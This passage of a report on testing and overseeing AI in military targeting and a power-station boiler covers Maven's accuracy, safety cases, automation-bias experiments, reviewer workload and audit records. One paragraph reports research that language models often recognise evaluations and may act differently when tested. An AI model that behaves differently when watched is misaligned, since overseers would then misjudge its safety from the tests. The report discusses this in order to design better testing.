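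Under this scheme, the boiler model is easiest to justify if it stays outside the safety function and the SIL applies to the conventional trip at 120 bar. The model can still affect safety by changing how often the trip is needed. Suppose the trip fails once in 1,000 demands and the plant needs it once every 20 years. The pressure will then exceed the limit without a shutdown about once in 20,000 years. If the model's bad proposals cause one demand a year, this will happen about once in 1,000 years, even though the trip is as reliable as before. The owner should therefore test how often the model pushes the boiler towards its limits.

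When engineers cannot show that a system is safe with a single number, they write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. For the launcher detector, the main claim might be that using it in open desert does not increase the rate of mistaken strikes. Supporting claims would cover the training images, error rates, analysts' checks and response to decoys, each with its evidence and assumptions. AMLAS, a British method published in 2021, sets out how to make such arguments for machine learning.

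A safety case makes it easier to see when a claim, such as one about decoys, has no test behind it. But people who write a safety case to win approval look for evidence that supports it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. For AI, much of the evidence comes from the developer, so somebody independent should be responsible for trying to find flaws in the safety case.

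### What is known about Maven's accuracy

Public figures on Maven's accuracy are old and mostly second-hand. York (2024), in *NYT*, cites a Bloomberg comparison in which soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and 30 per cent in snow. These figures describe the models of early 2024 and earlier, and should not be used to judge today's. They also leave out false alarms, so nobody can use them to calculate what share of Maven's flags were right.

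Earlier reports disagree about Project Maven's accuracy. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports an accuracy of about 80 per cent a week after combat trials began in December 2017. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book on Maven, reports that more than half of the early detections were incorrect. Special operators in Somalia found the first version useless and disconnected it. Both figures could be correct if they measure different things. When real targets are rare, a detector can classify 80 per cent of objects correctly even though most of its flags are wrong.

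The same models also performed differently from place to place. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of the book, reports that models' success rate fell from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the models performed poorly in snow and on tanks that had lost their turrets. An operating envelope that lists only "people" or "tanks" would not have covered these differences.

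No comparable accuracy figures for the current models appear to be public. Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition had not worked well on drones, although in 2025 Maven's algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. The problems included algorithms that arrived late and were difficult to fit to different drones, so this evidence does not show how well MSS works on satellite images. Vision models have probably improved a good deal since 2024, but the scale of use has also grown. By Manson's account, US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. At that pace, a 1 per cent error rate among approved targets would mean ten mistaken strikes a day.

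### Why language models are harder to test

A summary of 3,000 detections can fail in more ways than a detector's answer, which is either right or wrong. The summary may include a launcher that was never detected, omit the only important one, or present a guess as a fact. Testers can check it against a list of facts that a good summary must contain, but they also have to look for invented details, which nobody could list in advance. They have to repeat each test case as well, because the model may succeed once and answer differently the next time.

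Small changes in a prompt's wording or formatting can also affect a model's answers. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar et al., 2024) found that changing only the formatting, such as spacing and separators, could shift one Llama 2 model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That model is several generations old, and newer ones are probably less sensitive. Testers should still use the questions that staff actually type, including their abbreviations and spelling mistakes, because a carefully written test prompt may get a better answer than one typed by a tired analyst.

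A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. A model that detects a test does not necessarily change its behaviour, but if it does, the trials no longer represent real use, and running 3,000 more of them will not correct this.

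Testers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by replaying real records in the format the live system uses. They can also run the model in shadow mode, where it processes live data but nobody acts on its output, and compare the results with those from the earlier tests. Neither method can prove that a model has no hidden behaviour, so there is still a strong reason to keep a language model's permissions narrow, however well it scores.

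### Who tests in US defence

Directive 3000.09 leaves most testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to the armed service that develops them. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees developmental testing, which checks that a system can meet its design requirements (Defense Science Board, 2024). In operational testing, ordinary troops use the system in realistic conditions. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) sets standards for operational testing and approves the test plans of major programmes. The Pentagon's digital and AI office issues guidance on testing AI.

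Congress created DOT&E in 1983 after failures that included the Sergeant York air-defence gun and the M16 rifle, according to POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader (The Washington Times, 2025). In his memo, he predicted that this would save more than $300 million a year. He said the office performed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" and slowed weapons delivery, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*.

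*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but left staff with more work than they could handle and without the expertise to oversee some programmes. POGO counted 99 programmes that had dropped off the oversight list. In February 2026, the list included only 15 of roughly 110 active efforts on a fast-track acquisition route, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

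ArcaMax reports that House and Senate negotiators recorded their concern about the staff cuts and proposed $336 million for Pentagon test activities, about $18 million more than the White House had requested. But the administration wants to cut the office's own budget by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

NSPM-11 also ordered standard TEVV methods, which are the responsibility of the defence secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence. Two White House officials review the methods before publication "where appropriate", so outsiders may never see all of them. No public version seems to have appeared by early December, two months after the deadline. CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* observes that a standard is only as good as the means to verify it, and the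 memorandum's plan for an AI test range depends on Congress providing the money.

A separate law, the fiscal 2026 defence act, sets a slower timetable. It requires a standard assessment framework for the Pentagon's AI models by June 2027 and assessments of all major systems by January 2028 (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). A major system is one with at least 500 users a year, so MSS qualifies easily. Congress set no pass marks, and a dangerous tool with 50 users could be exempt from the mandatory assessment. If suppliers keep releasing models at the present rate, MSS will also have changed models several times by 2028.

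In the meantime, a Pentagon software instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 addresses some of the same issues. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that defence organisations must determine the risks of each AI capability for its particular use and verify its performance benchmarks before deployment. A person must also approve AI-written changes to safety-critical functions. These requirements can apply to decision-support software that the weapons directive does not cover, but each organisation decides which benchmarks are sufficient.

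### Field first or test first

Supporters of fast fielding argue that nobody can foresee real conditions from a test range. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Maven's models were unprepared for snow and Russian tanks. Manson told Bateman that the US targeting cell gathered new images, called its suppliers and had the algorithms retrained overnight. By May, the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine, with a record of 267 in one day. A year of independent testing might have produced a better model, but Ukraine could have lost the battle before it was ready.

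Delay can also lead to civilian deaths if the new tool is better than the old one. Kraus cites a member of the Maven team who argued that earlier deployment would have prevented the 2021 Kabul strike, in which US forces, operating without Maven, killed ten civilians. That is speculation, but the strike does show that the existing method makes mistakes too. Hegseth went much further in his January 2026 AI strategy, declaring that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This assumes the answer for every system before anyone has compared the risks.

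Those who want independent testing before deployment point out that field feedback is selective. Analysts complain about the false flags they see, but a launcher that the model missed prompts no complaint. Even after combat, the truth about a target often remains unknown. Developers and commanders who have staked their reputations on a tool also have reasons to interpret unclear results favourably. Drawing on GAO's findings, Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls".

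The development of MSS supports both fielding first and testing first. Probasco credits the Scarlet Dragon exercises for much of the platform's success, which is a good argument for early contact with users. But the exercises were just as much a series of tests, because exercise organisers know where they put the targets and can count the misses, which a unit at war usually cannot do.

Whether to test a component before or after releasing it to users depends on what happens when it is wrong. A tool that drafts supply requests can go to users within days, because they can correct its mistakes. A detector that feeds a strike queue can also go to users early, but only in exercises or in shadow mode, and independent testers should measure its misses and false flags before anyone acts on its output. In an emergency, a commander may have good reason to use it sooner, but the authorisation should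 then list the tests that have not been done.

### Accepting the remaining risk

For most Pentagon software, the formal approval is an authorisation to operate, in which a senior official reviews the system's security controls and explicitly accepts the remaining risk. This is mainly a cybersecurity decision, so MSS could be authorised without any official having accepted that its detector misses five launchers in every hundred. The owner therefore needs either a separate statement about performance or a broader authorisation that covers both security and performance.

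For the launcher detector, that statement might approve one numbered version for flagging possible launchers in clear daylight images of open desert, for six months. It would record that the detector found 95 per cent of launchers in tests and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of other objects, so about two flags in three will be false if one object in 100 is a launcher. It would require an analyst to check every flag against a second source and note that nobody has tested the detector against inflatable decoys.

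The official who signs should have authority over how people use the component and the power to refuse. A supplier's engineer or a programme manager with a delivery deadline is a poor choice. In the power station, the plant manager could sign after the safety engineers have reviewed the evidence. The authorisation should lapse on a fixed date, or sooner if someone changes the model, the conditions or the use. An official who is not ready to sign can leave the component in shadow mode while testers collect the missing evidence.

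## Designing the human decision

An authorisation can require an analyst to check every flag, but the check may still catch very little.

### What an approval needs

An approval counts as oversight only if the person giving it could realistically have refused. That takes five things:

- Time: the reviewer can finish the check before the action goes ahead, even when the queue is long.
- Independent information: the reviewer can consult evidence that does not come from the component, such as the original image and a report from another source.
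- Competence: the reviewer knows the subject and the conditions in which the component tends to fail.
- Authority to refuse: the reviewer can stop the action without first persuading the person who wants it.
- No penalty for refusing: a refusal in good faith does not count against the reviewer, even if the recommendation turns out to have been right.

A gap in any of these conditions can make the approval worthless. An hour for review adds little if the officer has nothing to examine except the detector's yellow box. Penalties are the easiest problem to overlook because they can exist without a written rule. If a commander praises the shift that approves the most targets, analysts learn that refusals are unwelcome. A boiler operator whose bonus depends on fuel savings has a similar reason to accept a low oxygen setting. The American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" does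 not specify these conditions, so the owner must define them.

Witnesses told a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 that military approvals often fall short of human control (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance. She said that AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and she doubted that a person supervising several systems could catch a wrong recommendation in time to prevent harm. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said that this speed also makes it hard to tell afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgment before a strike.

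Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, thought the debate paid too much attention to how autonomous a system is. He wanted policymakers to ask whether a system relies on statistical inference and how it fails in a particular environment. A small change in the input can produce a very different output, so an analyst who has seen the detector label ten launchers correctly can't assume it will get the eleventh right. Chapa called for special training for people who work with targeting systems.

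The witnesses in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* are researchers and human rights advocates, and none speaks for the Pentagon. They describe a risk that psychologists have been measuring since the 1990s, but they don't measure it themselves.

### How people respond to machine advice

Automation bias is the tendency to act on a machine's advice, or its silence, despite available evidence to the contrary. It leads people to miss events because the machine raised no alert, or to carry out instructions that their own instruments contradict.

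The best-known experiment, which the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues published in 1999, measured both. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes how 80 students flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half of them had an automated aid that announced the events and told them what to press. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

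The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none.

These students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81 per cent of events when the true figure was 94. Asking reviewers whether they trust a system is therefore a poor way to find out whether they check it. Students who believed the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the instruments made more errors of both kinds.

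The students with the aid responded correctly to more of the 100 events, 88.67 against 83.68 for those without it, although Aviation Today (2000) treated the experiment as a warning about modern cockpits. The aid prevented many common errors but introduced some rare ones. Whether it is worth using depends on how much harm each error does, and in a targeting cell the rare ones may be strikes on the wrong people. The students also had little at stake and were kept busy with a joystick, so the results may not apply to professionals.

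*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used a military task and a much larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person saw ten pictures of aircraft, for ten or seven seconds each, and classified each aircraft as friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the person could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested or still in testing, and they randomised whether the advice was right.

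People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the adviser was an AI, those who knew least about AI switched about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent among people with a little more background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. The researchers concluded that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

That is plausible, but switching is not an error in itself, because half of the advice was right. The participants also had good reason to take advice from anybody, because they were bad at the task. In five untimed practice rounds, they got an average of 2.65 right, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing.

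The most relevant recent evidence comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets did the same task in May 2025. In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the aircraft would reveal the right answer, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent. In only the trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for differences between the groups.

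Cadets also considered how well tested the adviser was, switching 8.5 per cent of the time for an extensively tested adviser and 4.6 per cent for one still in testing. The comparison group hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets' response is encouraging for anyone who plans to show test results to reviewers.

The study cannot show that military training caused the difference between the cadets and the public. The cadets were better at recognising aircraft from the start, scoring 77 per cent in practice against the public's 52 per cent. They also took the survey three years after the public did, and ChatGPT was released in between. No aircraft was real, and few cadets have had to make such a decision under fire. The study also could not test silent failures, because the cadets could correct an error only after the adviser had given advice on it.

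Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. That figure probably overstates distrust, because it appears to include trials in which the person's first answer already matched the advice. The evidence for this is the count of 516 cadet trials, which is close to the total number of easy rounds with an AI adviser.

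When people check a system's output, some don't look at the other evidence, some look but give it too little weight, and some look straight at a contradiction without taking it in. Giving an analyst a second screen helps only with the first problem. Expertise doesn't fully solve the others, since even experienced radiologists read mammograms less accurately when a decision aid makes a wrong suggestion.

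### Patriot and Milford Haven

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy missiles and planes. Human error also contributed, and the Patriot units' established practice was to default to the automated settings.

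Default settings for what a system may shoot at determine much of the decision before an operator sees anything. If commanders accept the factory settings instead of making those judgments themselves beforehand, a person at the console adds little protection.

Distrusting the machine can be just as deadly as trusting it too much. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, replaced that identification with their own mistaken judgment. A good design therefore has to help people accept sound advice as well as reject bad advice.

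The explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 involved no AI, but the operators had the same problem of a machine reading they could not easily check. During a process upset, a valve stuck shut while the control system showed it as open. Chemical Processing's *Lessons Learned From 1994 Texaco Refinery Explosion* explains that the operators thought liquid was flowing through, when they were pumping it into a closed vessel. They later tried to send the excess to a flare, but the flare system overloaded and a corroded pipe gave way. About 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour escaped, according to Process Engineering's *Luck helped mitigate Texaco fire*. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre records that a heater ignited the cloud 30 seconds after the pipe broke. The explosion happened on a Sunday, when few people were on site, and injured 26 people. Rebuilding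 cost about £48 million.

HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's safety regulator, lists two control-room faults that bear on the human decision. The screens gave no overview of the process, and there were too many alarms for the operators to respond well. A display comparing the flow of liquid into and out of the vessel would have contradicted the valve reading. Instead, two operators faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. They also kept trying to run the unit when they should have shut it down.

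IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, drew the lesson that a plant should have no more alarms than its control-board operator can effectively monitor. Two widely used guides give figures for an operator's alarm load. EEMUA 191, a British guide, treats an average of one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable for one operator in normal running, and fewer than ten in the ten minutes after a major upset as manageable. The American standard ISA-18.2 treats about 150 alarms a day as likely to be acceptable and about 300 as the most an operator can manage. Each Milford Haven operator's share was about 125 alarms in ten minutes.

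By these benchmarks, the boiler model's 288 proposals a day would take up nearly all of the operator's manageable load if each needed as much attention as an alarm. The owner could set the model to send a separate proposal only when the change is large enough to be worth a decision, and to combine smaller changes into one hourly proposal.

Nobody has published an equivalent benchmark for targets. The alarm figures don't transfer directly, because an operator can deal with many alarms in a minute or two, while a proper check on a target may take far longer.

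### A thousand targets in a day

US forces struck 1,000 or more targets on the first day of the war in Iran, ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System (MSS), according to CSIS. If each target needed 20 minutes of review, about 14 reviewers would have to work for 24 hours without a break to cover 1,000 targets. A single reviewer working over the same 24 hours would have about 86 seconds per target.

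| Reviewers working at all times | Time for each of 1,000 targets in 24 hours |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds |
| 5 | 7 minutes |
| 10 | 14 minutes |
| 14 | 20 minutes |
| 20 | 29 minutes |

This illustrates the pace and does not describe what happened in Iran. Military staffs often prepare targets months before a war, so people may have reviewed many of the 1,000 without time pressure. But a review can go out of date, as when US forces relied on old records and struck the school by mistake, so someone has to check again before the attack.

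The number of people who reviewed targets in Iran is not public. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* suggests that AI reduced the team to about 20, but that figure comes from the 18th Airborne Corps's exercises and the comparison with the 2003 cell of more than 2,000. If a cell of 20 worked in two shifts, ten people would be on duty at a time. Each of the 1,000 targets could then have 14 minutes of one person's time, but only if nobody spent time collecting intelligence, choosing weapons or assessing the damage.

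Stanley, the Pentagon's digital and AI chief, told Congress in May 2026 that AI tools had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Iran and cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He said the tools were built to "amplify human judgment". If the seconds cover only the time software takes to move a target from one system to another, the faster timeline did not reduce human judgment, but if they include the human review, there was hardly any review. Stanley also said that the time to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours, which would leave more room for human judgment.

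13,000 targets spread over six weeks would average about 310 a day, and four or five reviewers working continuously could give each target 20 minutes. The first day would require three times as many reviewers. A commander who staffs the cell for an average day will be short of reviewers when the force is hitting the most targets.

Fourteen review posts need about 42 people on eight-hour shifts, far fewer than the older cell's 2,000 staff. The main constraint is probably competence, since few people know the region, the weapons and the detector's weaknesses well enough to do the job.

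### The reports from Gaza

Reports about Israel's war in Gaza give more detail on review times, but the main facts are disputed. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli military relied heavily on target lists from an AI system called Lavender. Personnel reportedly approved its recommendations after about 20 seconds. The reported list of 37,000 people and error rate of 10 per cent are also contested; if both figures were right, the list would have contained 3,700 mistakes.

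According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, the Israeli military replied that Lavender is "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". The military said its systems were "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it" and called the reported figures "baseless in fact".

Later reporting has cast doubt on the 20-second figure. Kahn and colleagues cite a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation and conclude that early accounts of operators having only seconds were probably wrong. In their reading, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

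This second account is not obviously more reassuring. If analysts rushed, the remedy is more time and more analysts, but if commanders accepted weak evidence as a matter of policy, a careful analyst with an hour for each name would still approve people who met the low standard. An investigator would need to examine the rules for approval as well as the time spent on each name.

Volume matters in either case. A former chief of staff of the Israeli military said that one AI system could generate about 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 a year previously, according to Tech Brew. At 20 minutes each, 100 targets a day would need fewer than two reviewers working continuously, so a cell could review that many properly if its commanders wanted it to. But a list of 37,000 would take one reviewer 514 days without a pause.

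The Cove argues that the exact figures matter less than the absence of a published procedure for reviewing AI recommendations. That goes a little too far, since an analyst can open a second source in 200 seconds but not in 20. Still, without a written procedure, outsiders cannot tell whether people followed one.

### Does speed leave more time for judgment?

Critics say that human approval of AI recommendations is turning into a rubber stamp. Just Security warns that if operators defer to AI and lose the expertise to question it, their oversight could become "a procedural formality". Tech Brew reports that researchers also worry that people who leave the analysis to software for long enough become worse at catching its mistakes.

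Defenders reply that the software takes over work that never required judgment. Drew Cukor, who founded Project Maven, said in a March 2026 interview that analysts used to spend about 3 per cent of their time analysing data and 97 per cent gathering it. CSIS, which quotes him, argues that MSS can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports a similar argument from the head of that command, who claims that an AI agent did in two days what took a support officer six months, and that such speed lets people concentrate on critical problems.

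Cukor's figure allows a rough test of this argument. Suppose software did all the gathering, so that analysts spent their whole day on analysis. If the same staff then handled ten times as many targets, each target would get a little over three times as much analysis as before, and the defenders would be right. But if a hundredth of the staff handled the same number of targets, as in the comparison between 20 people and 2,000, each target would get only a third as much analysis as before, or a thirtieth if that smaller staff also handled ten times as many targets.

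Cukor was speaking loosely, so these results are only illustrations, but they show that the disagreement is about how commanders use the time software frees. That can be a great deal of time, and commanders decide whether to use it to improve checks, process more targets or cut staff. The tenfold rise in strikes suggests that they used much of it to process more targets.

Army Cyber Command has at least given a governance board the job of deciding whether each of its staff watch agents, which do routine tasks, may do a task unsupervised. As of October 2026, a person still had to oversee all of the agents' work. The arrangement lets the command reserve people's attention for decisions that need it. But people who watch an agent succeed at a routine task for a month can easily stop paying attention, so the board needs evidence that they would notice a failure.

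### Measuring what reviewers catch

An owner can measure whether reviewers are checking recommendations or just approving them. If *e* is the share of the component's recommendations that are wrong, and *d* is the share of those that reviewers catch, then the share of all recommendations that are wrong but still approved is *e*(1 − *d*).

Suppose a component makes 1,000 recommendations and 5 per cent of them, or 50, are wrong. If reviewers catch 90 per cent of these errors, 5 get through, but if they catch 40 per cent, 30 get through. The second arrangement lets through six times as many errors, even though the component is the same and the same person may be in the loop.

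The experiments produced very different values of *d*. Skitka's students followed 3.92 of 6 wrong instructions, so their *d* was about 0.35, and 33 of the 50 errors would pass. The West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8 per cent of the time, so their *d* was about 0.92, and 4 would pass. The tasks were artificial and very different from each other, so neither figure predicts how a real targeting cell would perform, and an owner has to measure *d* for its own reviewers.

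A more accurate component can also make its reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Suppose an update halves the error rate to 2.5 per cent, but reviewers become less careful and the share of errors they catch, *d*, drops from 0.9 to 0.7. Of the 25 errors remaining in every 1,000 cases, 7 or 8 would pass review, compared with 5 before the update.

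The owner can estimate *d* by planting errors. Someone outside the review team prepares recommendations known to be wrong, such as a fuel truck labelled as a launcher, and mixes them into the queue. If reviewers catch 45 of 50, the estimate of *d* is 0.9. Airports test baggage screeners this way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

The method has limits:

- Fifty planted errors give only a rough answer. With 45 caught, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 79 to 96 per cent.
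- Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. An error that every database shares, such as an outdated record of a building's use, is very hard to imitate.
- Reviewers who know about the test may look harder than usual. This is welcome if the planting never stops, but a one-week trial will give a flattering result.
- The rate probably falls when people are tired or busy, so the owner needs planted errors on the busiest shifts as well as the quiet ones.
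- A planted target could turn into a real strike if the safeguards fail. The software that sends orders must be unable to transmit it, and a cell that cannot guarantee this should plant errors only in exercises.

A reviewer who rejected every recommendation would have a perfect *d*, so the owner should also record how often reviewers reject correct recommendations. Planted errors provide no information about launchers that the detector never flagged, so the owner should keep repeating the pre-service test with unflagged launchers.

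### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Training has the best experimental support, but it solves only part of the problem. In a second experiment, Skitka gave each of 144 students one of three kinds of instruction before they used the same kind of aid. The table's last column applies each group's results to a batch of 50 wrong recommendations.

| Instruction | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | Implied *d* | Errors that would pass, out of 50 |
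|---|---|---|---|
| You can check the aid against the instruments | 3.84 | 0.36 | 32 |
| You must check the aid against the instruments | 3.31 | 0.45 | 28 |
| People tend to over-rely on aids, in these two ways, and you must check | 2.59 | 0.57 | 22 |

Only the last group did significantly better. Ordering people to check did not reliably make them do it, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" next to each instruction on the screen. Many organisations would try one of those two measures first because they cost almost nothing. Students who received the successful training still followed more than two out of six wrong instructions, and they were no better at noticing events that the aid had missed.

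Adding a second reviewer is the traditional safeguard, but it may not reduce errors. When Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared pairs of students with students working alone, the pairs made just as many errors of both kinds. In theory, two reviewers who each catch 40 per cent of errors would together catch 64 per cent if their misses were independent, so 18 errors in 50 would pass instead of 30.

The students in each pair were hardly independent, however. Both looked at the same display and could see the same wrong instruction, and the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to solve. An analyst who joins late, sees that a colleague has already accepted the target and has other work waiting is in much the same position. A second reviewer has a better chance of helping if they see the evidence before the colleague's verdict, though the experiment didn't test this.

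Requiring reviewers to make their own judgement before they see the system's advice forces them to look at the evidence and makes any disagreement with the system visible. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found the most effective designs make people engage critically with a system's output and verify it independently.

The aircraft studies are weaker evidence than they seem for having people judge before they see the advice. Everyone in them judged first, so they cannot show whether people would have done worse in the opposite order. Their participants followed wrong advice far less often than Skitka's students, who saw the instruction straight away, but those students were also operating a joystick, which may explain some of the difference. An owner could test the effect of order on its own system by having half of the shifts judge first and the other half see the advice first,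 then comparing how many planted errors each half catches.

Judging first also takes time, and in some jobs it defeats the purpose of the component. An analyst can't search a whole desert by eye before seeing what the detector found, but can look at a flagged patch of image without its label and write down what the object is. The cell can also search a small random sample of the unflagged areas in full.

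Workload caps follow directly from the arithmetic of pace, but the evidence for them is indirect. Milford Haven shows the effects of extreme overload, and the alarm guides rest on long industrial experience. A cap for targets could limit each reviewer to, for example, three an hour. When more arrive, the commander has to add reviewers, postpone some targets or openly accept a shorter check. Postponing a target may let a launcher escape or fire. If there is no cap, however, the checks get shorter without anyone having decided that they should.

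Telling people that they will be accountable for a result may not make them check it more carefully. When Mosier, Skitka and Heers told airline pilots in simulated flights that they would be accountable, it had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation did double-check more and make fewer errors. But that may reflect the kind of pilots they were, so it doesn't show that an organisation can create the feeling by requiring a signature. Pilots also tended to "remember" seeing cues that had never appeared, which is a good reason to have reviewers mark evidence as they use it.

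The Cove proposes several procedures for a commander who has 90 seconds to approve a strike on an AI recommendation. In one, the operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's name and any doubts about the data, and the commander repeats each before deciding. Another requires a second authority to approve strikes when the risk to civilians exceeds a set level. A legal officer's script includes the questions of whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI" and what the officer would ask with ten more seconds.

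An experienced practitioner made these proposals, but nobody appears to have tested them. The question about independent evidence is central because a "no" should stop the strike. Reading out a confidence score may do harm by making a doubtful target seem certain. A score of 0.94 sounds like a 94 per cent chance that the strike is right, when at most it is the chance that an object has been labelled correctly.

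### The two approvals redesigned

In the targeting cell, the analyst would first see an unlabelled image patch and record what it shows. The screen would then show the detector's label, the date of the image and a report from a second source. If the analyst and the detector disagree, the target would go to another analyst who has seen neither answer.

The approving officer would see both judgments, what is known about civilians nearby, and the age of every record behind the target. "Refuse" and "need more information" would be as easy to press as "approve". If the officer didn't answer in time, the target would go back to the queue rather than being approved by default. Someone outside the officer's chain of command would review the refusals, to look for faults in the component and to make sure nobody suffers for refusing.

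The boiler operator needs much less. The operator would have to decide only when the model's proposed change to a setting exceeds a fixed amount. Next to each proposal, the screen would show the exhaust oxygen from a second analyser that the model does not use, along with the carbon monoxide reading. If the operator is busy with alarms, the proposal would expire and the boiler would keep its present setting. A missed proposal wastes only a little fuel, so the plant can let most of them expire.

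## Keeping records that allow a decision to be reconstructed

An analyst who writes down what an image shows before seeing the detector's label has made an independent judgment, but nobody can prove it later unless the system keeps the note. The audit trail is the protected record from which an investigator can reconstruct a decision. An owner can work out its contents from the questions that an investigator would ask after a mistaken strike or a boiler trip:

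- What data did the system have? The record needs a copy of the data and the age of each item.
- What did it show? The record needs the model's full output and the part of it that appeared on the screen.
- Who decided? The record needs each person's identity, what they opened and what they chose.
- On what authority? The record needs the order or job role that allowed that person to decide.
- What would a different input have produced? The record needs the exact model, settings and prompt, so that someone can run the component again.

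The age of the data matters because an old entry can look as reliable as a new one. A commentator cited by Small Wars Journal (2026) says the Iranian school that US forces struck had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016. A recent satellite image next to an undated entry reading "military facility" would have made that target look well supported.

A decision record needs a copy of the database entry the analyst used, because a link will show any later correction instead. If the entry wrongly listed a school as a military facility and someone has since corrected it, an investigator who follows the link will see it listed as a school.

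Identifying who authorised a decision can be hard, because people on a busy shift may share a login or use a screen where a colleague is still signed in. The House Armed Services Committee's *Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation En Bloc Package #1* (2026) lists a proposed pilot programme to test commercial technology that would authenticate a human authorisation and attribute it to a particular person.

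### A sample record for one target

This invented record follows one detection through the targeting cell with the redesigned approval screens.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record number | T-0417, linked to detection D-2291 and fire order F-0088 |
| Source data and age at approval | Satellite image, 57 minutes; radar report, 11 hours; database entry on the site's use, last verified 14 months ago. Copies attached |
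| Models and versions | Detector 4.2; language model 7.1, which wrote the summary; ranking algorithm 2.0 |
| Settings and prompt | Detector flags objects scoring 0.80 or more; language model's randomness set to zero; full prompt and retrieved documents attached |
| Output and confidence | "Launcher", 0.91; "fuel truck", 0.07. Summary attached; it carries no confidence score |
| Alternatives shown | Artillery in 6 minutes, aircraft in 19, drone in 34, or keep watching. The "fuel truck" score did not appear on the screen |
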